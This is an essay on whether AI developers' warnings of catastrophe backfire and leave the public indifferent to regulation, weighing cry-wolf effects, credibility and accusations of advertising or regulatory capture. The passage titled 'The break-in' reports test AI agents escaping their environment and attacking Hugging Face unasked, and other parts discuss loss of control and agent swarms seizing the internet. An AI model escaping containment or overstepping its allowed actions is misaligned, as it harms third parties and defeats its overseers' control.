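# Do AI developers' warnings of catastrophe make the public indifferent to regulation?

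## What does it mean to say the warnings backfire?

For years, leaders and staff at companies that build AI have issued developer warnings, which are public statements that AI could cause a catastrophe. The most serious ones are about extinction risk, the chance that AI ends humanity. Existential risk is a broader term that also covers a future where people survive but permanently lose control.

Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* opens with a well-known example. In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement with hundreds of other researchers and executives. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Manufacturers don't normally talk like this.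 In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick paper saying that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious car makers exist.

Critics think such warnings do harm by making the public indifferent to regulation. In the strongest version of their argument, people find it hard to believe a warning of catastrophe from the firm that sells the product. Years then pass in which the product gets more useful, the firm gets richer and the catastrophe doesn't come. People stop listening to the firm, as they would to any source with a poor record and a stake in the matter. They also take the danger less seriously, because they heard of it from the firm, and regulation less seriously, because the firm was asking for it. This indifference can hinder regulation even if nobody campaigns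 against it, because restraining a rich industry takes political pressure from voters. The argument doesn't assume that the companies are lying or that the danger is imaginary.

### Two versions of the claim

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who takes the risk seriously, raised this worry in 2023. He thought AI capable of threatening humanity was probably more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30, though he could not rule out something sooner. But scientists, chief executives and politicians were staking their reputations on a danger that much of the public took to be close. He imagined a 2028 in which AI had brought benefits and some ordinary harms but nothing near a catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 would then look a bit silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book about economic and ecological collapse, does to many people now. The worst period of risk would only be starting,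 and leaders would be harder to persuade than in 2023. He advised saying plainly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive.

He was describing a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones were false alarms. A false alarm is a warning, sincere or not, of a harm that does not arrive when and how the warning said. Readers objected that AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so few people would look back and think the warners had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that this was a strong counter-argument. One reply is that impressive products that people enjoy using also look harmless.

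Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, also argues that the extinction warnings backfire, but he does not believe them at all. He calls them criti-hype, meaning criticism of a technology that also advertises its power, and complains that journalists repeat the figures without asking for evidence. He says the warnings are already doing harm because citizens "no longer know what to believe". When a company announces a new danger, Jones cannot tell whether the danger is real or the company is about to sell shares. When companies call for regulation, he says, people begin to suspect regulatory capture, in which the rules end up serving the firms they ought to restrain.

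Jones takes seriously the risk that AI could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he complains that round-number predictions of extinction make the public take that risk less seriously.

These predictions differ in timing. Ó hÉigeartaigh predicts that the warnings will lose credibility after some years without a catastrophe, which nobody can test properly until those years have passed. The effect Jones describes should already be visible in what people believe and which rules they favour. His own views count slightly against his claim, since he deeply distrusts the warnings and still wants AI regulated.

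### The boy lied

In Aesop's fable, the shepherd boy repeatedly tricks the villagers, so they ignore him when a real wolf comes. The moral of the Greek version is that nobody believes liars even when they tell the truth. People now use "crying wolf" for sincere false alarms as well as lies. This obscures an important difference, because an honest false alarm should reduce trust in a speaker less than a lie does.

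When an honest warning doesn't come true, how much trust the speaker should lose depends on how likely they said the harm was. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. A listener who takes the figure as exactly 10% might think it equally likely that Hubinger is right and that the true risk is zero. If the decade passes safely, the listener's estimate of the chance that he was right should fall from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1), or about 47%. If he had said 90%, it should fall to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 9%. The cry-wolf worry is that real listeners may well treat the two cases alike. Anyone who checks a warning of human extinction will also find it unfulfilled, because nobody would be alive to see it come true.

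A warning can also look false because it worked. Programmers spent years fixing the date bug that threatened computers at the start of 2000. Very little broke, and many people concluded that there had never been a problem.

People can stop responding to warnings even when the warnings are honest. If losing his flock would be a hundred times as bad for a shepherd as running up the hill for nothing, he is right to call for help dozens of times for each real wolf. His neighbours have less to lose, so they will reasonably stop coming sooner.

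Writers disagree about which of these cases fits AI. Jones describes the warnings as self-promotion presented as caution. David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders are sincere but denies that their sincerity gives anyone else a reason to agree. He argues that they belong to a close community whose members have talked one another into extreme conclusions. Listeners can therefore doubt a speaker's honesty or judgement, which correspond to the two parts of source credibility, how honest and how expert an audience thinks a speaker is.

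### Who is speaking

"The AI companies" is too coarse a label for the people who give the warnings, because they have different interests. A chief executive has the most obvious interest in the product, and Michael Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings can double as advertising. Hubinger has no product launch to present, but he is still a company employee. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Giving up a good salary looks like a sign of sincerity, but Karpf expected him to have another well-paid job, in AI safety, within about a week.

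Outside scientists have no AI developer's salary to give up, and their statements are not developer warnings. Statements by former staff are a borderline case.

The speakers also know different things. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, points out in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon spent about three years inside OpenAI and Anthropic and is well placed to report what people there think. But Marcus sees little reason to think that staff at these companies have the broad expertise outside technical subjects needed to judge how a machine would kill everyone. Philip Ball goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), saying that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

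A chief executive's false alarm damages that executive's credibility. It also damages the independent scientist's if the public ignores these distinctions and groups everyone together, as Jones does with his "Tech Bros". The 2023 statement cannot have helped the public tell them apart, since executives and researchers signed the same sentence.

### From the warning to the vote

Disaster research offers a model of how people respond to warnings. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) reviews studies of floods, earthquakes, chemical leaks and other emergencies. People hear a warning, work out what it means, decide whether to believe it and whether it applies to them, then choose what to do and do it. They typically repeat these stages whenever new information arrives. People also often check a warning with others before they act, which researchers call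 milling (National Academies, *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems*, 2018).

For AI the last stages are political, since nobody can evacuate. The chain that the critics have in mind runs as follows:

1. People hear the warning.
2. They judge its source.
3. Their belief in the danger changes.
4. Their support for rules changes.
5. The priority they give to those rules changes.

The claim is true only if damage at the second step carries through to the fourth or fifth, and the effect could stop at several points along the way.

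The backfire could stop at distrust of the speaker, which need not become disbelief in the danger. Mileti and Peek report that people who suspect a source of lying, or even of holding back part of the truth, may lose the ability to believe further messages from that source. People can still learn about the hazard from somebody else, and Mileti and Peek recommend warnings that come from a mix of scientists, officials and reputable organisations. People can even distrust the companies in general and still believe them about the danger. In Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, who directs that digital rights group, says that nobody can really trust anything these "self-interested billionaires" say, but that people should take them seriously about the danger and that strict regulation is urgent.

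People can also support rules without believing the warnings, or worry about AI without calling for rules. Jones rejects the extinction story and wants guardrails for other reasons. Karpf worries about what the industry will do to society and thinks it will never restrain itself, but he sees no point in asking the present US government for serious regulation because he doesn't trust it to deliver. He would rather slow the building of data centres, and says he would strongly favour pressing for regulation under a different administration. A pollster could easily record him as lukewarm on regulation for reasons unrelated to developers' warnings.

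The content of a warning also matters. Mileti and Peek advise describing the hazard concretely, because a vague warning leaves each listener to imagine a different danger. They note that some people hear a 50% chance as near certainty, while others hear it as rather unlikely. They also advise telling people exactly what to do. Psychologists call a message that tries to change behaviour or opinion by describing a threat a fear appeal. They use efficacy for the belief that something can be done about the threat and that one can help do it. An extinction warning with no instructions describes a threat without giving people any sense that they can help prevent it. Someone might believe every word of it and still put the subject out of mind, even if they trust the speaker.

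Jones's inference from confusion to inaction is also weaker than it looks. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people left the area as officials had advised to leave, and Mileti and Peek report that most of those who left cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason. Leaving home is a personal precaution and quite different from supporting a law, but it shows that people who did not know what to believe were not indifferent.

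### Four results that are easy to confuse

People who say that the warnings backfire may have any of four results in mind. Each needs its own measurement.

| Result | A question that would measure it | What it is easy to mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief in the danger | How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe within a stated period? | Dislike of AI executives |
| Distrust of the companies | How honest, and how expert, is this speaker about the risks of AI? | Doubt that the risks exist |
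| Opposition to regulation | Do you favour or oppose this particular rule, or don't you know? | Having no opinion, or doubting that the government could enforce the rule |
| Low salience | Which issues matter most to you, or decide your vote? (with no list to choose from) | Lack of concern about AI |

Support for regulation here means the share of people who tell pollsters they favour rules on AI companies. Salience is how high the issue ranks among a person's concerns, especially when voting. Support can be high while salience is low, because someone may tell a pollster that AI companies need strict rules and then vote entirely on the price of food.

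None of these questions shows by itself what caused people's answers. To test whether warnings affect them, researchers can run a survey experiment, showing different messages to randomly assigned groups so that differences between the groups' answers can come only from the messages or from chance. Asking the same question every year shows whether opinion has changed, but many things besides warnings can change it.

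A warning backfires when it moves opinion in the opposite direction to the one it calls for, which is a narrower meaning than critics often give the word. Suppose 60 people in every 100 favour a licensing law for AI companies, and a first warning raises that to 66. If a later, equally strong warning raises it only to 67, the second warning still helped a little, but the response has weakened. The reason could be a cry-wolf effect, or it could be message fatigue, in which people who have heard a message too often grow weary of it and avoid it, even without a false alarm. If support stays at 66, the second warning had no effect. It has backfired only if support drops, say to 62.

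Indifference to regulation is different from hostility to it. A hostile person opposes regulation and may act on that view, for instance by voting against a candidate who proposes a law. An indifferent person may favour the law or have no opinion on it, and does nothing either way.

The warnings can also make people hostile to the companies that issue them. Capital Brief describes founders who repeatedly told the public that their product might replace people or worse, and who now seem baffled when people believe them. This is a backfire for the companies. But these people believed the warnings, and their anger at the companies seems at least as likely to increase demand for regulation as to weaken it.

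## Have the developers' warnings been false alarms?

Most of the warnings that AI companies and their staff have given since 2019 don't specify when the harm would occur, so it is hard to call them false alarms. One early warning more or less failed, but it was about spam and fake news, not catastrophe.

### From spam to extinction

By February 2019 OpenAI had built GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and six colleagues announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that the company would withhold the full model and release a much smaller one. They feared people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. They didn't say when this would happen or how likely it was. They were "not sure that it is the right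 decision", and they knew some other researchers could build a copy, but they hoped a delay would give the field time to discuss the consequences.

Others took the worry seriously too. In an update that August, OpenAI noted that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had held back the large versions of GROVER, a similar model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing and conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

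This is the closest case to a false alarm in the record, but whether it was one is arguable. The staff had described a possible misuse but had not predicted that it would happen, and the delay may have prevented some abuse. OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as later models wrote more reliably.

Talk of extinction predates GPT-2. Capital Brief reports that Sam Altman told a conference in 2015 that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be some great companies in the meantime. He may have been joking. In 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". He gave no date for the catastrophe in either remark, so the fact that it hasn't happened yet doesn't show he was wrong.

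The one-sentence statement that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed in May 2023 is more careful and even harder to judge true or false. It contains no date, no probability and no account of how AI would kill everyone. The signatories said how high the risk should rank among the world's priorities. People can disagree with that ranking, but no event could prove it false.

The harmlessness of the chatbots of 2023 doesn't count against the warning either, because at least one signatory, Amodei, was worried about systems that nobody had built yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the 2023 calls to pause AI development made little sense to him, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying the dangers of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on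 bacteria.

Amodei gave much clearer numbers in his warning about jobs. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. He didn't say how likely this was. The five years end in May 2030, so it's too early to tell whether the forecast is right.

In January 2026 he returned to larger dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a 38-page essay in which he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently. Because the warning was conditional, it would not count as a false alarm if governments intervened and nothing terrible happened.

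That April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. This was mostly a claim about what a model could already do, which outsiders can check, and it has held up fairly well. Dawn Song, whose team tests AI systems on such tasks, wrote in July that the most advanced agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) can now find and exploit flaws in real software. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, dismisses the extinction claims but accepts that automated hacking has reached a frightening new scale and speed. This evidence does not show how much damage such hacking will do, and Anthropic did not say when to expect that damage.

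Song's remark accompanied *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan. They warned, again without giving a date or figure, of a "real risk" that once AI systems took over AI research, AI would start to improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing that improvement.

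### September 2026

On September 8, Coxon announced his resignation on X and claimed that people at the AI companies sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. His claim is about what his colleagues believe, so an anonymous survey of AI company staff could check it now. The survey couldn't show whether they are right, and "could" doesn't specify how likely that outcome is.

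Coxon also made a nearer forecast, that "by the end of next year [2027] things could be out of control already". Marc Hyden quotes him in *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, an article for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. People will probably argue about what counts as out of control.

Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. His estimate of more than 10% within a decade covers the period to September 2036. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that this is a personal estimate. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) behave as intended. Unlike the estimate, this claim is about the present, so people can examine it now.

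In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period runs from March to September 2027. He gave no probability, and he assumed that AI would keep improving at an accelerating rate and that the agents would behave about as badly as some already did.

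Amodei's rivals backed him the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, Altman agreed by lunchtime that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct in the evening. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). These statements endorse a remedy but don't show whether Altman, Musk or Hassabis also expects that AI agents will be able to seize the internet by next autumn, so they don't count as three more forecasts.

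The warnings also changed as people passed them on. Amodei wrote about what a swarm might be capable of, and Berkowitz summarized this as a takeover that could come in as little as six months. Bode wrote that Coxon believes software could soon gain full human-level awareness, but Coxon did not discuss awareness in the resignation posts. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered nine experts under a headline about AI killing everyone "very soon". The Associated Press was more cautious and attributed the fear to "some" of the people working on AI. Anyone who remembers only the more dramatic versions may later count failed predictions that the original speakers never made.

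Here is how the main warnings stood at the start of December 2026.

| Warning | Harm | Deadline | Stated odds | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, February 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, spam | None | None | Little misuse found by November 2019 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | None | None | Open, with no date on which it could fail |
| Amodei on jobs, May 2025 | Loss of half of entry-level office jobs | May 2030 at the latest | None | Open |
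| Anthropic on Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Serious cyberattacks | None | None | Hacking ability borne out, extent of harm open |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI development outruns human control | None | "Real risk" | Open |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Loss of control, then possibly everyone's death | End of 2027 for the first, end of the decade for the second | None | Open |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Everyone's death | September 2036 | Above 10% | Open |
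| Amodei, September 2026 | Agents able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 | None | Open |

### Why a quiet year proves so little

Hubinger's warning is the only one in the table with a numerical probability, but it is among the hardest to check.

If we take Hubinger's figure as exactly 10% over ten years and assume that the yearly risk *r* is constant, then (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *r* is about 1.05%. The chance that the first year passes safely is therefore about 99% if he is right, and 100% if AI poses no risk of extinction. A safe year is very weak evidence for deciding between these two views.

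A listener who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Hubinger is right should lower it to 49.7% after one safe year (0.9895 ÷ (0.9895 + 1)). That chance should fall to 48.7% after five safe years and 47% after ten.

Assuming a constant risk probably makes the early years look more informative than they are. People who fear extinction mostly fear systems more powerful than today's. If the risk were zero for five years and then about 2% a year for the next five, the total would still be about 10%, and the first five years without a catastrophe would be no evidence against that figure.

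If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on hundreds of days, we can check whether it rains on about a tenth of them. We can't check forecasts of human extinction this way, because there is only one humanity. Even if a hundred researchers all put the risk at 10%, the same event would settle all their forecasts.

Another problem with phrases like "within the next decade" is that the deadline moves each time someone repeats them. If Hubinger says the same thing in 2030, the deadline will be 2040. He might be right to say it, because under a constant risk the danger over the next ten years is always 10%. But to an outsider he would look like someone who keeps postponing the catastrophe. I suspect that a warning that never expires irritates critics more than the size of the number does.

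None of this is evidence that Hubinger is right. Years without a catastrophe don't refute his forecast, but they don't support it either, and his sincerity is no substitute for reasons. Critics can fairly ask how, step by step, AI would escape control and kill people, because some of those steps can be tested long before the last one happens.

Amodei writes that AI is beginning to build better AI, and that since about the summer of 2026 this has made progress drastically faster across the industry. Jones writes that there is no evidence of this. Outside evaluators with access to the companies' records could do much to settle the question, and the answer would matter far more to the extinction estimate than another year without a catastrophe.

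Amodei's forecast about the internet does have a deadline, September 2027, but it could also be excused if it failed. He wants the companies to slow down so that it doesn't come true. If they do and nothing happens, he can credit the slowdown, just as programmers can credit their repairs for the quiet start to the year 2000. He was also describing what a swarm would be able to do, and it might never use that ability. The forecast would be much easier to score if he had named in advance a test that such a swarm would pass.

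### The case that the warnings have failed

Hyden's article for the R Street Institute opens with dates on which people expected the world to end, including 21 December 2012, which some took from the Mayan calendar. He presents AI as the latest such fear. These failed predictions are a reasonable argument against panicking whenever someone predicts the end of the world. They are a weaker argument about AI, because some leading AI researchers share the fear, whereas scientists did not believe the 2012 prediction.

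Jones makes the charge more directly. He lists the industry's past alarms about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and concludes that "None of that has come to pass." It is more than three years too early to say this of the 2025 jobs forecast, and the extinction statement gave no date by which to judge it.

His argument about the industry's promises is stronger. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and some fifteen years ago Musk expected a man on Mars within ten. Both deadlines passed without the forecasts coming true. These failures are relevant because an AI that could kill everyone would have to be extremely capable, and technology executives often expect too much too soon. However, Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, writes that AI has repeatedly advanced faster than she expected, even as she kept revising her predictions.

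Defenders of the warnings reply that hardly anyone can cite a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that has turned out false. They say critics often count calls for regulation as predictions, but a person can want safety tests for large models without forecasting a disaster if the tests don't happen, just as people fit smoke detectors without expecting a fire that year. Some campaigners and policy groups did propose strict controls on models no more powerful than ones already in use, and these proposals now look excessive. Most of those groups were not AI developers, though the public may not distinguish between them.

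The reply is correct, but few predictions have failed partly because the developers seldom name a date by which they could fail, so the clean record does them little credit. Bode's objection that the extinction claims are "completely unsubstantiated" is stronger, since a claim can lack good evidence without having been proved wrong. Someone who accepts his objection should ask the companies for evidence, while someone who thinks the warnings have already failed has less reason to ask for anything.

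### The break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Both those who think the developers' warnings have been false alarms and those who disagree have to explain how this incident fits their view.

Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he is alarmed that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and he thinks more capable agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. Coxon calls the incident a warning shot and believes it has made agreements between American companies to slow down more likely. Bode thinks the researchers were frightened because their company's hacking software had done what they programmed it to do. Jones, writing in October, does not mention the incident, although he counts attacks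 on critical infrastructure by rogue AI among the serious risks.

The incident was a small loss of control, not the catastrophe that anyone had warned of. It does not prove the warnings right, but it makes it hard to argue that nothing the developers feared has happened.

How much the break-in should change anyone's mind depends on how surprising it would have been if the danger were imaginary. A sceptic might have expected AI agents to misbehave in minor ways that engineers then fix, in which case the break-in is weak evidence. But suppose such an incident is even 10% more likely if Hubinger is right than if there is no risk of extinction. A listener who was evenly split should then raise their confidence in his view from 50% to 1.1 ÷ (1.1 + 1), or about 52%. That step is small, but roughly as large as the step in the other direction after ten years without a catastrophe. If the incident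 is twice as likely on Hubinger's view, the listener should go to 67%. The disagreement over what the break-in meant therefore deserves more attention than the number of years without a catastrophe.

The first deadlines fall in 2027. Amodei's forecast of the internet takeover expires in September, and Coxon's forecast of loss of control expires in December. Ó hÉigeartaigh imagines the public in 2028 finding the alarm of 2023 a bit silly. That public would also have these two forecasts to look back on, which are much more definite than the 2023 warnings.

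## Do the warnings serve the companies that give them?

The warnings serve the companies to some extent. Even a sincere warning can be useful to the person who gives it, and when warnings lead to draft laws, the companies lobby for versions that suit them. But there is little sign that AI companies invented the danger to make money, and there is good evidence that at least one of their leaders feared it long before he had a company.

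In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander responds to critics who think the warnings serve the companies. Some think the warnings advertise the product, others that they distract people from harm AI is already doing, and others that they prepare the ground for regulatory capture. Alexander thinks all of these accusations are clearly false.

The accusations have different consequences for regulation. If the warnings are advertising, people have a reason to doubt the danger. If they are a distraction, people should want rules about the problems they distract from. If they are an attempt at regulatory capture, people should examine who drafted the rules.

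### Advertising

Warnings of catastrophe can help AI companies sell their products by implying that those products are very powerful. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely deal with your work emails. He argues that the industry has to promise something extraordinary to attract the huge investments it needs for a business model he calls speculative. Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio replies that a sincere warning can still work as advertising, even if the speaker doesn't intend it to.

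The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021, mainly for academics and journalists who accept a company's boasts but call the result terrible instead of wonderful. Such critics can advertise the AI industry even if they hate it. Jones applies the word to the companies themselves.

It is plausible that warnings help sell AI, but there is little evidence that they do. Showing this would require evidence that customers or investors who hear the warnings pay more than those who don't. Serazio doesn't offer such a comparison, and his research points slightly the other way. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs, with AI shown organising book clubs and helping with children's fan letters. If the threat of extinction sold subscriptions, some of the commercials would probably mention it.

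Investors are a more likely audience for this kind of pitch, because they are betting on how powerful AI will become. Anthropic's filing to go public, discussed at the end of this section, shows how one company addresses them.

### Distraction

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to call for more research rather than fight the findings directly. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, contrasts the tobacco companies, which cast doubt on present harm, with AI executives, who direct attention to possible future harm and so make discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information look minor. It notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks.

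His main evidence is a change in how officials talked. He finds no mention of societal collapse among the AI risks listed in American government documents from 2016 or European Commission documents from 2021. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement that company heads had signed in May, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. Kayser-Bril writes that some months afterwards she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

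This sequence fits the accusation, but it fits other explanations too. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and officials might have started to discuss more extreme risks because AI had suddenly become much better. The EU still adopted the AI Act in 2024, kept its rules on discriminatory uses, and added duties for the developers of the most powerful models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the rules, but mainly because it thought they burdened European business, a concern that has little to do with extinction.

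Kayser-Bril's stronger point is that nobody who signed the March 2023 call for a pause actually paused. Elon Musk signed it and founded an AI company the same year. But this is evidence about Musk more than about the industry, because Altman and Amodei did not sign.

The supposed strategy is also a rather odd way to avoid regulation. The tobacco companies argued that the evidence was too weak to justify rules, whereas AI executives give their opponents a reason to regulate them. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that they planned it in a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. A later section describes experiments on whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms.

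### Regulatory capture

In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson explains how capture works. A company that can't get rid of a law tries to control the officials who enforce it. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states and approved no new major carriers in 40 years.

The worry is that a government frightened enough by AI would let only a few trusted companies build it, and that these would be the companies already building it. The best evidence for this is probably Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement came out, when he proposed a new agency to license the most capable AI models. A licensing agency can keep newcomers out, as the aviation board did.

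In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Matthew Petti argues in *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Reason, 2026) that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that concentrate AI in fewer hands and make it less transparent.

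Sacks's version fits some laws much better than others. A month before his post, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so it is poorly suited to crushing small companies, though it might burden a start-up that grows quickly. Altman's licensing proposal is easier to abuse, because the agency could refuse to license a newcomer at all.

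People who fear regulatory capture don't necessarily want less regulation. Sacks does, but in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, and wants to stop Anthropic and OpenAI from designing the rules. The same accusation could lead readers to oppose regulation or to demand a stricter kind.

### Alexander's reply

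Alexander has three replies. The first is that AI experts with no stake in a big company are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

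He also cites well-known individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, now warn the public. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

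This is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear. It doesn't quite show that outsiders are just as worried as company staff, because Alexander gives no matching figures for staff. The survey question also counted outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so the answers are not estimates of extinction alone. And Hinton is a former insider, since he worked at Google until 2023. These caveats don't support the idea that companies made the danger up, but the survey can't show why their executives choose to talk about it.

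Alexander's second reply is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate.

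That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually coordinate with an international body. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley remembers that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Hedley's suggestion resembles what Amodei proposed to the industry in September 2026. Amodei can't have come up with the idea to promote Anthropic's shares, because he began pursuing it before Anthropic existed.

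But early sincerity doesn't rule out commercial use later. A doctor may honestly believe in a treatment for years and then open a clinic that sells it. He still believes in it, but he now has a reason to repeat the belief, stress the parts that bring in patients and avoid looking for evidence against it. Selection also helps explain why the founders' fears fit their business. Many people feared superintelligence in 2013, and most of them did not found AI companies. Those who did had concluded that the danger was a reason to build AI themselves.

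Anthropic's fears fit its business especially well. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it exists because, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front. This argument depends on the danger being real, since nobody would need a particularly careful company to build a harmless technology. Lansing also thinks talking openly about the risks makes Anthropic look trustworthy to a suspicious public. This seems a more realistic commercial benefit than the one Serazio describes, because customers may well pay more for a careful supplier than for a frightening one.

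Alexander's third reply is that such a plot would be incredibly dumb, and events in 2026 support him. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence after Coxon resigned, arguing that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity. Sacks used the same resignation to demand a pause in Anthropic's sale of shares. A company that wanted only to impress customers could surely have chosen a message that didn't give politicians a reason to ban its future products.

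This argument works well against the claim that the warnings are a conspiracy, but less well against Kayser-Bril's account, in which executives repeat what seems to work and need not be clever. Companies do many things that turn out badly for them, and a warning might help a company for years before it becomes a liability.

### Sincere, and still not to be believed

Karpf would concede most of Alexander's second point without changing his mind. He doubts the judgement of staff like Hubinger and Coxon, not their honesty, and regards the marketing hype as a by-product of their warnings. He blames their conclusions on the Rationalist movement, a close community that grew up online around methods for thinking more clearly. He writes that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to it, and compares it to a cult whose members have built their careers, fortunes and relationships around the belief that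 they reason better than others.

If he is right, Coxon's resignation and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign are weaker evidence than Alexander thinks. They show that these men believe in the danger, but people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Former employees are also not independent witnesses if they learned their views in the same circle as the colleagues they left.

The conference survey is harder for Karpf to explain, because more than half of 1,580 researchers are unlikely to belong to one subculture. He could reply, with some justification, that ticking 10% on a questionnaire takes little thought and commits nobody to anything. But he would still need another explanation for why so many people outside the community didn't tick zero.

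His prediction about conduct is more useful because it can be checked. He says that Rationalists want the industry to regulate itself, or at least want its leaders to reach agreements that governments then adopt, because they are so sure of their own abilities. He also expects Altman, Musk and Amodei to say whatever suits them at the moment and drop promises that become inconvenient. So he trusts the staff's sincerity much more than their bosses'.

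### What the companies lobbied for

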